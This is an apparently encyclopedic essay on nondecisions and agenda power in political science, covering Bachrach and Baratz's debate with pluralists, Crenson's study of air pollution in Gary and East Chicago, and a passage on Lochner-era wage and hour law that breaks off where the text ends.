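# Nondecisions as exercises of power that entrench the status quo

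## Decisions, nondecisions and the two faces of power

In political science, a nondecision is the suppression of a demand before it becomes an issue for public decision, or the blocking of that demand afterwards. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea in articles of 1962 and 1963 and a book of 1970. They held that people can exercise power by winning once a matter is on the agenda, and also by keeping matters off it, which they called the second face of power. When officials never take up a question, the status quo usually stays in force and continues to benefit the same people. Legal scholars similarly argue that a judge who declines to rule leaves the current winner in place. Critics have since brought similar charges against legislatures, universities and AI assistants that will not answer political questions.

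The idea came out of a quarrel over who governs American cities.

### Ruling elites and the New Haven study

The sociologist Floyd Hunter published *Community Power Structure* in 1953 after studying Atlanta, which he disguised as "Regional City". He used the reputational method, in which a researcher asks well-informed residents who the influential people are and treats the names that recur as the leadership. The study depicted a city ruled from above. In the passages that Lukes (2005) reproduces in *Power*, Hunter describes top leaders who agreed on most big questions and controlled what public and private agencies spent on health and welfare. Most residents had no voice in policy. The leaders met dissent with warnings, threats and, in extreme cases, violence, or cut the dissenter off from work and income. They also used the city's associations, from luncheon clubs upward, to "keep down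 public discussion" of anything they had not approved.

C. Wright Mills, another sociologist, made a similar case about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). He added that when people at the top of large organizations fail to act, that failure "is itself an act" and often matters more than the decisions they do make.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained that neither author had seriously examined specific cases. In 1958 Dahl set out what a strict test of the ruling-elite hypothesis would need:

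- The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
- There is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the elite's preferences run counter to those of any other likely group.
- In those cases the elite's preferences regularly prevail.

Dahl then published a study of this kind on New Haven, Connecticut, as *Who Governs?* in 1961. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl followed decisions in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged the people who successfully initiated proposals to be the most influential. These were different people in each field. Wealth and social standing also overlapped little. Wolfinger (1971) points out in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that only 24 people were among both the 231 Social Notables and the 238 Economic Notables Dahl counted. Scholars who used Dahl's approach called themselves pluralists,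 and they saw their findings as good news about local democracy in the United States.

### The objection of 1962

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) observed that sociologists studying American towns repeatedly found power held by a few people, while political scientists repeatedly found it held by many. They concluded that each group's assumptions and methods had predetermined its findings. They accepted the pluralists' criticisms of Hunter and so were not defending the ruling-elite thesis. Stone (2006) later described their position as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

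Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers who study only who wins open disputes will miss the issues that never come up for dispute. They drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that organization is "the mobilization of bias" and that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". "Mobilization of bias" refers to the values, rules and procedures of an institution that favour some groups and issues over others.

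In the first face of power, A openly takes part in a decision and B loses as a result. In the second, A takes part only by sustaining the values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view. A can do this openly, as in congressional fights over cloture, the vote that ends debate on a bill. But Bachrach and Baratz thought the most successful use of this second face left no decision on a specific issue for a researcher to find. It also didn't require a plot, since people might dominate a city without being conscious of it, just because nobody had ever seriously challenged them.

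Bachrach and Baratz took examples from Dahl's own evidence. Dahl had reported that New Haven's Economic Notables chiefly wanted to stop tax increases, that their best means of doing so were the mayor and the Board of Finance, and that mayors found it expedient to appoint businessmen to that board. But he discussed tax levels only in general terms and did not examine the board's actual decisions or their effect on the public schools. This was a real gap because education was one of the three fields in his study.

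Their other example concerned Mayor Richard Lee and the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents that backed Lee's urban renewal programme. The commission neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as evidence that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee avoided bringing it proposals it would oppose. The political scientist Carl Friedrich used the term "anticipated reactions" for cases where people adjust or drop a demand because they expect a powerful party to resist it. In such cases, the absence of vetoes does not show whether a committee is very weak or very strong.

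New Haven was a poor example for their argument. Wolfinger, who had watched Mayor Lee and his lieutenants at work, answered that the commission's silence was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission's local reputation had suffered somewhat because it was seen as the mayor's tool. By one measure of programme size, New Haven's urban renewal came to about $790 per resident in 1966, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. A mayor constrained by a cautious elite is unlikely to have built so much, although the total does not show which kinds of renewal Lee never thought worth proposing.

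Anticipated reactions can also restrain the rich. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which Delbert Miller, using the reputational method, identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have barred agreements requiring workers to join or pay a union, but they were afraid of how others would react if they supported it publicly. The proposal failed, and the existing rule survived to the benefit of the unions.

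Baldwin defends Dahl on different grounds. Dahl's 1957 definition of A's power over B, as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, is wide enough to cover control of the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz never cited that definition. They attacked one of the six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, the one that counts successful proposals and vetoes. Baldwin is right that Dahl had not overlooked agenda control as an idea, but the 1962 objection that the New Haven research could not have detected it still has force.

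### Power as a relation: the 1963 account

A year later Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, tried to put the argument on a firmer footing by defining power first. They rejected the everyday notion that a person has power in the way a person has money. Power, for them, is a relation between people, and it exists only when all of the following hold:

1. A and B are in conflict over values or over a course of action.
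2. B complies with A's wishes.
3. B complies out of fear that A will otherwise take away something B values more than whatever defiance would have gained.

The threat works only if B understands what A wants, regards the penalty as a loss, and believes that A would impose it.

They illustrated this with an armed sentry who shouts at an approaching man to halt or be shot. If the man stops from fear, the sentry has exercised power. But suppose the man is a trained soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too, so the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. If a saboteur instead ignores the order, rushes the gate and is shot dead, the sentry has used force but, in their terms, has failed to exercise power, because the saboteur never complied. In a last case, a man who wants to die but cannot bring himself to take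 his own life deliberately walks on, and the sentry shoots him. The dead man exercised the power in this encounter, even though the sentry had the gun, because the sentry faced dishonour and prison if he did not fire.

Bachrach and Baratz then separated power from its neighbours with a hypothetical Southern town whose white residents face a federal court's desegregation order.

| Residents | Why they behave as they do | Concept |
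|---|---|---|
| State and local officials, businessmen | They fear contempt charges, boycotts or lost profits | Power |
| Moderates | They find the ruling reasonable, or at least accept the court's procedure | Authority |
| People who follow those they respect | They think the ruling wrong but worry about their standing | Influence |
| The mass of residents | They conform with little awareness of having changed sides | Manipulation |
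| Defiant officials | They refuse, and go to jail or pay fines | Force |

Bachrach and Baratz defined nondecision-making in 1963 as a situation in which dominant values, accepted rules of the game, existing power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. Officials continue to make decisions, but only on "safe" issues.

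Their real-life case came from *Small Town in Mass Society*, Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a rural community they called Springdale. The school administrators there had basic grievances. They also knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled all town issues by unanimous vote, and that people without professional training held most leadership positions. The administrators decided to keep their grievances to themselves because they expected that the town's leaders could and would use authority, power and influence against them. Nobody else made any decision about the complaints.

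The case fits Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition of nondecision-making better than their 1963 definition of power. Nobody gave the administrators an order or announced a penalty. If they kept quiet because they had seen the leaders punish others, they were responding to a tacit threat, which Bachrach and Baratz count as power. But if they accepted the unanimity rule as reasonable, they were deferring to authority, like the soldier who halts for an unarmed sentry. A nondecision is therefore an exercise of power, in their strict sense, only when fear of a sanction explains the silence.

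Some people in Springdale did speak up. Wolfinger points to the Community Club, whose members prodded the village board to act. When they had gathered enough support for a measure, the board gave way because its members anticipated that a rival slate of candidates would otherwise defeat them.

### Deciding not to decide

Bachrach and Baratz explicitly distinguished nondecision-making from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide", which they treated as negative forms of ordinary decision-making. A body decides not to decide when it has a question before it and openly chooses to leave it unanswered. The Springdale village board would have done this if the administrators had brought it a pay claim and it had voted to shelve the claim. But the mobilization of bias was enough to keep the administrators silent, so no claim reached the board.

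A court that turns away a case has not made a nondecision under this definition, and the concept excludes the techniques for avoiding a ruling that the legal scholar Alexander Bickel called the passive virtues. The two kinds of inaction leave different evidence. A shelved claim has a claimant, a date and a body that declined to act on it, so a researcher can ask what happened next and who gained. To study a suppressed demand, a researcher must first establish that the demand existed. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but maintained that the latent issue and the bias acting on it can be observed. Matthew Crenson later tested this claim in his study of air pollution.

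The boundary between nondecisions and decisions can shift during a conflict. When an issue that had stayed off the political agenda begins to reach it, as the demands of Black Southerners did in 1963, its opponents are likely to use the mobilization of bias directly and consciously. They are then making decisions in the ordinary sense, and they risk discrediting the arrangements that had protected them.

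### The wider definition and the Baltimore study

Critics kept asking how anyone could prove that a nonevent existed. Bachrach and Baratz responded with fieldwork in Baltimore on how the anti-poverty effort related to city politics, and published it as *Power and Poverty* in 1970. During their research, a major riot exposed long-submerged racial tension and started an open conflict between leaders of the inner-city Black population and the white political elite.

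The book redefines a nondecision as a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's values or interests. The word "manifest" broadens the concept considerably. In 1963 the concept covered grievances that never became issues, but by 1970 it also covered demands that people had voiced openly and that officials then defeated. A decision not to decide can also qualify, provided that it thwarts a challenge to its makers' values or interests.

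Bachrach and Baratz named several means of making nondecisions:

- **Force**, the most direct. Hunter had already reported violence as a last resort in Atlanta.
- **Sanctions**, such as the threat of losing a job.
- **Co-optation**, which means drawing challengers into an institution so that they press it less hard from outside.
- **Appeals to norms or procedure**, as when opponents call a demand illegitimate or send it to a committee that will not release it.
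- **Changes to the rules**, which put a new barrier in front of the people making the demand.

The Baltimore examples that Wolfinger picks out of the book belong to the milder end of this list, since none involves force or a new rule. Bachrach and Baratz counted conservative appointments to municipal boards and commissions as nondecisions. These come closest to control through procedure, because a demand made in proper form goes to people likely to refuse it. They also counted the liberal majorities on municipal task forces, which look more like co-optation. Their most surprising example was the city's leading business association, which tried to help the poor and warmly supported racial integration. They argued that its support for integration helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents apart, which weakened the militants' political leverage. If this is suppression at all, it works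 through norms.

Wolfinger thought the concept of a nondecision had become "so protean as to lose all utility", and observed that under the new definition a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision with every victory. The examples partly support this criticism. If conservative boards and liberal task forces both suppress challenges, a body's composition cannot distinguish suppression from ordinary politics. The obvious alternative test is what poor residents would have obtained if the boards, the task forces or the business association had acted differently. Bachrach and Baratz had urged researchers to look at who benefits from existing arrangements, yet Wolfinger found that their book did not describe how Baltimore distributed public benefits and burdens, and made almost no use of their own survey of residents. The Baltimore study is therefore better evidence that officials and business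 leaders could channel protest than that anyone in particular gained by it.

### Covert control or institutional bias

The political scientist Geoffrey Debnam made a more precise objection. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control with the mobilization of bias. In covert control, particular people work behind the scenes to stop a demand, as when a chairman quietly buries a petition. The mobilization of bias occurs when an institution's values and procedures stop a demand, whether or not anyone intends that result. An example is a unanimity rule that defeats petitions of every kind.

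Unlike covert control, bias need not have an author or a target, and it may work against the people in office. Debnam noticed that the 1970 definition of a nondecision excludes such cases because it covers only challenges to the decision-maker's own values or interests. If a mayor wants to build public housing and the city's unanimity rule prevents it, the bias has worked against the decision-maker, so no nondecision has taken place under that definition. Debnam accepted inaction as a matter of community power if a researcher could show that it was intentional, and thought the ordinary analysis of decisions was adequate for finding such cases.

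Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied that Debnam's argument was contradictory because it held that the methods of decision-making analysis could detect the acts in question but also described those acts as nonevents that nobody could observe. They were right about the inconsistency, but the distinction still holds. Bachrach and Baratz had always meant to include barriers that people create or reinforce unconsciously, and the terms "decision" and "decision-maker" fit those barriers poorly. An account of why a particular issue went unheard needs to establish whether someone arranged this, because removing an official who suppresses petitions doesn't remove a rule that defeats them.

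They also suspected that their own conception of "interest" was too narrow to analyse a consensus in which nobody dissents, openly or covertly, and that their error might lie in relying on people's own views of their interests. Here they cited Crenson and Steven Lukes.

In 1974 Lukes proposed a third dimension of power, the shaping of what people want so that they never form a grievance. Under pressure from the pluralists, Bachrach and Baratz had accepted that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or covert, must assume that the consensus is genuine. Lukes asked why one should rule out the possibility that power had produced the consensus. This is hard to prove, because contented people and people whose wants others have shaped may behave in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, the researcher needs an independent account of their interests. Lukes at first supplied one by treating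 power as always contrary to the interests of those subject to it. Baldwin reports that Lukes withdrew that claim in 2005, with teaching and parenting among the counterexamples, and accepted that people have many interests that conflict with one another. A steelworker, for example, may want both clean air and a job at the mill.

### Whoever prevails, or one party

If a nondecision protects the status quo, here the existing distribution of benefits and burdens in a city, someone is better off than they would have been under the change that others wanted. The side that gains can differ from case to case. New Haven's businessmen had an interest in preventing tax increases, so inaction on taxes suited them. In Seattle, businessmen wanted a new law and the unions were content with the existing one, so inaction would have helped labour.

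An advantage to whoever currently prevails is therefore different from a partisan effect, which favors a particular party or political camp. A rule that requires a large majority for any new law protects existing statutes from their opponents, whether the statutes are conservative or liberal. The rule clearly favors one side on each question, but the gains may roughly cancel out over many questions.

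The partisan effects of nondecisions will not cancel out if one camp usually defends existing arrangements while the other usually seeks change, because even perfectly consistent inaction then steadily favors the camp that defends them. Nor will they cancel out if the body declines to act on some subjects and acts readily on others, in which case the advantage depends on the choice of subjects. We cannot tell from a single nondecision whether either pattern exists or the side that happened to be ahead received only a passing benefit. A charge of partisan effect therefore needs evidence from a run of cases, including some in which the other party stood to gain from inaction.

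## Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, 1949–1962

The best-known attempt to demonstrate a nondecision with evidence is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. It grew partly out of his 1969 University of Chicago dissertation on "non-issues in city politics." Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. A city that does nothing leaves few events to study, so he compared cities that did nothing with similar cities that acted.

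### Two neighbouring steel towns

Gary and East Chicago are neighboring cities in Indiana, at the southern end of Lake Michigan. According to Lukes, who discusses Crenson's study, the two cities were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago took action to clear its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. The status quo here is the absence of a local ordinance to control air pollution, which lasted thirteen years longer in Gary.

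One of the two differences Crenson pointed to between the cities was that Gary was a one-company town. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, recounts that neither Gary nor its mill existed before 1906, and that U.S. Steel's engineers built even the waterworks. East Chicago had several steel companies, so an official who offended one of them put less of the local economy at risk.

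Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. American party machines sought specific benefits they could trade for support. Clean air benefits everyone in a city, including the other party's voters, so party leaders had little to gain by campaigning for it. The costs fall on a few firms, which have strong reason to resist.

Ignorance of the danger can explain at most part of Gary's delay. In October 1948 a smog killed about 20 people in Donora, Pennsylvania, where a subsidiary of U.S. Steel ran a zinc works. East Chicago acted the following year. In 1955 the American Planning Association's *Air Pollution* listed Donora with Poza Rica in Mexico (1950) and London (1952) as places where the air had taken in more pollution than it could absorb and still sustain life. Gary still had no ordinance after all three disasters. Crenson thought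 the issue emerged there largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act.

### How U.S. Steel delayed the issue

In Crenson's account, the company's influence passed through three stages:

1. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people expected U.S. Steel to object.
2. Activists then did raise it, and for several years their attempts came to nothing.
3. When the city finally passed an ordinance in 1962, the company's presence decisively shaped its content.

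The silence of the first stage is a nondecision under Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition, but the failed attempts of the second stage count only under their wider 1970 definition.

U.S. Steel did very little at any stage. One activist recalled that its executives would nod sympathetically, agree that air pollution was terrible and "pat you on the head", but never committed themselves either way. "If only there had been a fight," the activist said, "then something might have been accomplished!" Crenson concluded that the company's inaction probably mattered more than its actions.

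Silence can work better than opposition. A company that publicly fights an ordinance has to give reasons, such as the cost of new equipment, which its opponents can dispute. It also gives newspapers something to report and the council something to bargain over. U.S. Steel stayed silent, so Gary's officials had to guess how much regulation the company would tolerate, and a cautious official would guess low.

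Crenson's boldest claim was that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to suppress the issue. Merelman's *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) contradicts this. Merelman called the scholars who relied on nondecisions "neo-elitists" and accused them of trying to revive the elitist theory of power. He argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the best guide to what people now expect from the powerful. By that reasoning, people would have no reason to defer to a company that had never shown its power.

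The two positions are closer than they look, because U.S. Steel had shown its strength before the period Crenson studied, when it built Gary. Greer adds that the company filled in part of Lake Michigan with the special consent of the Indiana legislature, and in effect turned the Grand Calumet River, a public waterway, into its private property. Officials in the 1950s could infer much about the company's power from this history without a new warning. Crenson's phrase therefore describes the company's conduct on air pollution accurately but is misleading about where its reputation came from.

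U.S. Steel was the most likely to have benefited from Gary's delay in adopting an ordinance like East Chicago's of 1949. It could postpone spending on controls while its neighbours faced local regulation. How much it gained depends on how strictly East Chicago enforced its rules, because the date of an ordinance doesn't show how clean the city's air became.

### The survey of 51 cities

Gary had both a dominant company and a strong political party. Either might explain the delay, and comparing Gary with East Chicago could not separate their effects. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 American cities. The sociologists Peter Rossi and Robert Crain made the data collection possible, and staff of the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organization, worked on the study.

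Crenson first established that differences in actual pollution levels and in the social characteristics of the populations could not by themselves account for the differences in how cities treated the problem. He then looked at the political conditions in which the issue tended to appear. Lukes reports the results as tendencies:

| Condition in the city | What tended to happen to the pollution issue |
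|---|---|
| Industry had a reputation for power | It did not flourish |
| Industry stayed silent about dirty air | Its chances fell |
| The party organization was strong | Its chances fell |
| The party was strong and industry had a reputation for power | The strong party improved its chances |
| Business and industrial development was a local concern | Leaders tended to ignore it |

Crenson explained the fourth result by supposing that a strong party facing a powerful industry would use the issue to gain some of that industry's influence. Gary had both, so going by the survey, its party should have helped the issue along. Yet in the comparison with East Chicago, that party is one of the reasons for Gary's delay. The survey thus supports Crenson's claim about the company better than his claim about the party.

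Crenson measured industry's power by its reputation, and his use of reputation is easier to defend than Hunter's in Atlanta. Hunter took reputation as evidence that certain people ruled, and pluralists had long complained that a reputation for power does not guarantee control. Crenson treated reputation as a cause in its own right. If officials hold back because they think a company is powerful, their belief is the thing to measure, whether or not it is true.

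The direction of cause and effect is a harder problem. If activists had already beaten the local mill over smoke, the city's leaders might well rate industry as weak because of that defeat. Interviews conducted afterward would then show a link between weak industry and active debate over pollution, even if industry's reputation had never deterred anyone from raising the issue. Ratings from before the issue arose would be stronger evidence.

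The fifth result challenged the pluralist assumption that issues rise and fall independently of one another. Crenson found that collective issues tended to promote one another, while cities absorbed in attracting business tended to neglect air pollution. He read this as evidence that civic activists who promote one issue can drive others off the agenda. But people in those cities could also have simply cared more about jobs.

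### Grievance, mechanism and counterfactual

Lukes argues that every claim about power implies a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened without it. An open conflict supplies one ready-made. If A wants one thing and B another, and A wins, we can assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. When no conflict is visible, the researcher has to justify the counterfactual some other way and also show how A prevented B from acting. For Gary, a proof needs three parts:

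1. **A grievance.** Residents wanted cleaner air, or would have wanted it with fuller information and a free choice. The claim fails here if they knew about the smoke and accepted it.
2. **A mechanism.** The company's conduct or reputation kept that want from becoming an ordinance. The claim fails if residents and officials would have stayed quiet whatever U.S. Steel did.
3. **A counterfactual.** Without the company's influence, Gary would have acted sooner. The claim fails if something else would have held the city back anyway.

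The grievance is easiest to establish for the years when Gary had anti-pollution activists. For earlier years, Crenson assumed that people would rather not be poisoned, which he said rested on "the opinion of the observer concerning the value of human life". The political scientist Nelson Polsby had objected to this kind of reasoning in 1963. He argued that an infinite number of things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders should not pick out the ones that they consider important but residents do not. He made an exception for outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get.

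Crenson's case meets Polsby's condition for its later years, and evidence from nearby makes it more plausible that it does for the earlier years too. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *Pride and Pollutants* reports that residents of the Whiting-Robertsdale area, in the same industrial belt, protested about fumes from a Federated Metals plant before 1940. A city court in neighbouring Hammond found the company not criminally liable. Federated Metals then built a taller smokestack for $50,000, and by March 1940 the protests had stopped, according to a city health inspector. People in the district therefore saw bad air as a grievance, and were willing to press a company about it, a decade before East Chicago's ordinance. However, Federated Metals did not dominate a whole city as U.S. Steel dominated Gary.

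Lukes argues that a failure to act can have definite consequences if acting would have had them, which answers the objection that nothing happened because the company mostly did not act. If an open fight would have put smoke on the agenda, then the company's refusal to fight helped to keep it off. The activist's complaint supports this for the second stage. The evidence for the first stage is the company's reputation, its place in the local economy and the pattern across 51 cities.

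Lukes adds that an actor exercises power only if it could have known the consequences of what it did or failed to do. In his view, cigarette companies did not exercise power over smokers' health before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful, but a drug company that neglects to test a dangerous product does, because it could have discovered the danger. After Donora, U.S. Steel could hardly claim that nobody suspected industrial smoke was dangerous.

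The weakest part of the proof is the counterfactual, which rests on the comparison with East Chicago. If Gary's party organization would have blocked an ordinance by itself, removing the company's influence would have changed nothing. Lukes calls an exercise of power "operative" when A's conduct is sufficient to produce a result that another sufficient cause would have produced anyway. U.S. Steel would still have exercised power in that sense, but one could no longer say that it delayed Gary's ordinance by thirteen years.

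Residents might also have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to any company. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that staying out of collective action can be rational because one person's effort is so unlikely to benefit them. Clean air is a textbook example, but Olson's argument applies equally to East Chicago, where people got an ordinance. The argument better explains why pollution was a hard issue everywhere than why Gary was so late.

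### Wolfinger's objections and Frey's reply

Wolfinger opened an article in December 1971, the same year Crenson's book appeared, by observing that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept itself, which he thought rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were hard or impossible to collect. Even the data that researchers could collect, he argued, would not support sensible conclusions about who held power.

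Crenson's book draws on the dates of ordinances, pollution levels and interviews with political leaders, all of which researchers can obtain. Bachrach and Baratz had conceded in 1970 that direct questioning would achieve little, because the people involved might be unaware of what had happened, want to hide it or be preoccupied with defeat. Crenson partly avoided this problem, since a leader can say who has power in a city without admitting to having suppressed anything.

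Another of Wolfinger's arguments is harder to answer. If people with certain interests don't behave as a researcher's theory says they would when left alone, either someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which. Comparing Gary with East Chicago helps, because similar people there behaved as the theory predicts, but it can't settle the question, because the cities might differ in some way nobody measured.

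Wolfinger also thought the concept "superfluous". Political scientists were already studying how different forms of government affect policy, and how people acquire political attitudes, without using the word "nondecision". For example, research on how a legislature's organization affects what it produces is a study of the mobilization of bias under another name.

In *Comment* (1971), a reply the journal printed with Wolfinger's article, the political scientist Frederick Frey, who had refereed the article, called himself a "noncombatant" and proposed a two-step procedure. The researcher first uses theory and comparison to establish where one would expect people to attempt influence. If the attempts don't occur, the researcher then looks for whatever prevented them. Frey cited Crenson's new book, which follows much the same order. Crenson uses East Chicago to establish what one would expect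 in Gary, then proposes U.S. Steel's reputation as the obstacle.

Frey's definition of power is difficult to apply to Gary because it requires, at a minimum, some influential behaviour by whoever has influence. U.S. Steel responded to the air pollution issue largely with evasive answers and silence. Evasion can count as behaviour, but in the years before anyone approached the company, it had not even given evasive answers. For those years, the claim that U.S. Steel exercised power has to rest on its earlier conduct and how officials interpreted that conduct. This also bears on Debnam's complaint that the literature confuses covert control with institutional bias.

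In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Wolfinger wrote that he and Frey now agreed that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory and that analysts who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. He credited Frey with rescuing the idea of nondecisions from its ideological setting, and denied that any researcher had ever disputed the point about open conflict. Dahl, for instance, had counted proposals adopted without opposition as evidence of their sponsors' power in New Haven.

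In Gary's first stage, though, nobody sponsored a proposal, so Dahl's measure had nothing to count. Wolfinger was right that one could describe the 51-city survey as ordinary comparative research and drop the term "nondecision" without losing any findings. But the idea helped Crenson identify what to explain.

### Jobs or clean air

The main rival explanation is that Gary's residents knew about the smoke and put up with it because the mill paid their wages. Lukes leaves room for this explanation when he says that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that pollution control does not necessarily mean unemployment.

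*Environmental Inequalities* (1995), by the historian Andrew Hurley, covers the years 1945 to 1980 and draws on newspapers, census data, union grievance files and interviews with former steelworkers, executives and residents. A student review, *Hurley, Andrew. Environmental Inequalities* (2019), summarizes the findings. Hurley found that in the 1940s everyone in Gary initially put economic security ahead of their desire for clean air and water. Local government looked for ways to filter the drinking water rather than challenge U.S. Steel over what it put into the lake, because officials feared that environmental protection conflicted with economic progress.

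This is serious evidence against the simplest version of Crenson's account, in which Gary's residents wanted clean air and a company satisfied with the status quo kept them from getting it. Residents who ranked clean air below wages still wanted it, so they still had a grievance. But the evidence makes it doubtful that Gary would have acted in the late 1940s, when East Chicago did, even without the company's influence. If most residents put wages ahead of clean air then, an ordinance might have failed even in an open vote.

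Hurley argues, however, that race and class shaped who suffered from pollution. Inside the mill, Black and Mexican workers had the least healthy jobs. Outside it, segregation confined most Black residents to the midtown area, which in the 1940s happened to be away from the city's worst air. The statement "Gary preferred jobs" therefore groups together people who endured quite different harms for the same wages.

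Their wishes also changed. Hurley describes middle-class campaigns for cleaner beaches and open space. Steelworkers fought over conditions in the plant, sometimes through unofficial strikes, and Black residents combined environmental demands with demands for civil rights. Richard Hatcher was elected Gary's first Black mayor in 1967. For a while, a coalition across race and class pressed U.S. Steel to reduce emissions from its coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for the furnaces. The coalition broke up in the face of the company's resistance and the priorities of the Nixon and Carter administrations. Disposing of waste in dumps on land or in wells deep underground also offset some of the gains in cleaner air.

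Greer's study of water pollution in Gary allows a comparison with air pollution in the same city. The Gary Works had been the largest single polluter of Lake Michigan for decades, but water pollution did not become an issue in local politics until Hatcher campaigned on it in 1967. Nothing came of his promise of a water ordinance after the election. His administration did make serious efforts to control the mill's air pollution, with moderate success.

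U.S. Steel dominated Gary in both cases, so its power alone cannot explain why the city pursued one issue and neglected the other. Greer offers several reasons for the neglect of water:

- Most of the mill's discharges drifted away from Gary's water intake and reached Chicago's water system three to four days later, so residents felt the harm less directly than they felt dirty air.
- Hatcher did not control the Board of Health for his first three years, or have a majority on the City Council in his first term.
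- Senior officials gave water a low priority and knew little about the state of the river.
- Local people who wanted environmental reform were concentrating on the air.
- Officials had a "tacit fear" of a quarrel with U.S. Steel, largely because they thought that pressure might drive the company out of Gary.

The last reason is close to what Crenson proposed for air pollution, and Greer attributed it to people inside City Hall. He also thought the fear had a basis in fact. The cost of pollution controls often contributed significantly to companies' decisions to close older mills, and working-class people had good reason to suspect they would end up paying for environmental reforms.

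The power explanation and the jobs explanation are therefore hard to separate. An official who keeps quiet to protect local jobs is acting on what voters want, but is also anticipating how the company would react. The effect of U.S. Steel's silence depends on whether pollution controls would have closed the mill, as people believed. If so, residents faced a hard trade-off and the silence changed little. If the company could have afforded the controls, its silence left a false belief in place, and the company gained from it.

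People at the time had reason to doubt that clean air always meant lost jobs. The American Planning Association's *Air Pollution Control* pointed out in 1950 that smoke is wasted fuel, and that some industries had recovered valuable chemicals from their own emissions. Pittsburgh's county, another steel district, promoted smoke control with the slogan "Save Money — Don't Throw Smoke Away." Gary's officials could have asked the company what it would cost to cut smoke at the Gary Works, though these examples do not prove that it would have been cheap.

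### When control weakens

Lukes proposed another way to find out what people want: watching how they behave when those above them lose some control over them. He cited the reactions of Czechs when the Communist government relaxed its control in 1968, and India's Untouchables, many of whom at various times converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered a way out of caste. Such behaviour suggests that earlier acquiescence was not wholehearted, though Lukes admitted that such evidence can never be conclusive.

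John Gaventa applied a similar idea in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of a poor mining valley in Appalachia where a British-owned company had controlled most of the land since the late nineteenth century. Residents had gone for long periods without openly challenging the company. Gaventa traced their behaviour over several generations to see what they did when the company or its allies weakened, or when residents gained resources of their own. Crenson had compared two towns, whereas Gaventa mainly compared different periods in one place. This avoids the problem of unnoticed differences between towns, but people's wants may change over the years along with the balance of power.

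Gary went through a shift of this kind when the state and federal governments threatened to regulate its air. The issue then emerged, as Crenson's account would lead one to expect if fear of U.S. Steel had been holding it down. But outside regulation also changes the bargain over jobs. A company has less reason to leave a city with strict rules if it will meet similar rules elsewhere, so residents who had always wanted both clean air and wages could now ask for clean air at less risk to their wages. Public concern was also rising across the region. The Encyclopedia of Chicago records more than six thousand complaints a year about air pollution in Chicago by 1964. Fear of U.S. Steel would explain the timing of Gary's ordinance, but residents' growing worry about smoke would explain it almost as well.

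## Wage and hour laws in court, 1905–1937

Inaction on wages is harder to identify than Gary's inaction on smoke, which was clear because the city had no ordinance until 1962. Even without a minimum wage, a state's courts and police enforce the property rights and contracts that shape every bargain over pay. Whether the state is doing nothing depends on the baseline, the situation against which someone judges a policy to be action or inaction, neutral or partial. The US Supreme Court described a minimum wage in 1923 as money taken from employers, but in 1937 it described the lack of one as a subsidy to some of them.

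### Bakers' hours and women's wages

New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week, according to Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*. Joseph Lochner, a bakery owner convicted of breaking the limit, took his case to the Supreme Court. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *Lochner v. New York*, write that the justices of the time agreed a state could use its police power to restrict contracts in order to protect the community's health, safety or morals, but not merely to benefit one group at another's expense.

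Supporters of the law said that long hours amid flour dust in badly ventilated cellars harmed bakers' health. Opponents thought its real purpose was to help organized labour against small bakery owners. Henry Weismann fought for the law as a union leader, but later became a bakery owner and helped to represent Lochner.

The Court struck down the limit in 1905 by five votes to four. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that bakers could look after themselves as well as other workers could, and that baking was not unhealthy enough to justify the restriction. He did not object to the act's rules on plumbing, ceilings and washrooms. Justice John Marshall Harlan, in dissent, noted that the law might partly reflect a belief that employers and bakers were not "upon an equal footing", and that need often drove bakers to accept exhausting terms.

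In *Lochner*, the Court openly struck down a law that New York's legislature had passed in response to a demand, so the case was neither a nondecision nor a decision not to decide. It bears on inaction because the ruling left in force whatever hours an owner and a baker agreed on, and the majority treated those agreements as what exists when government stays out.

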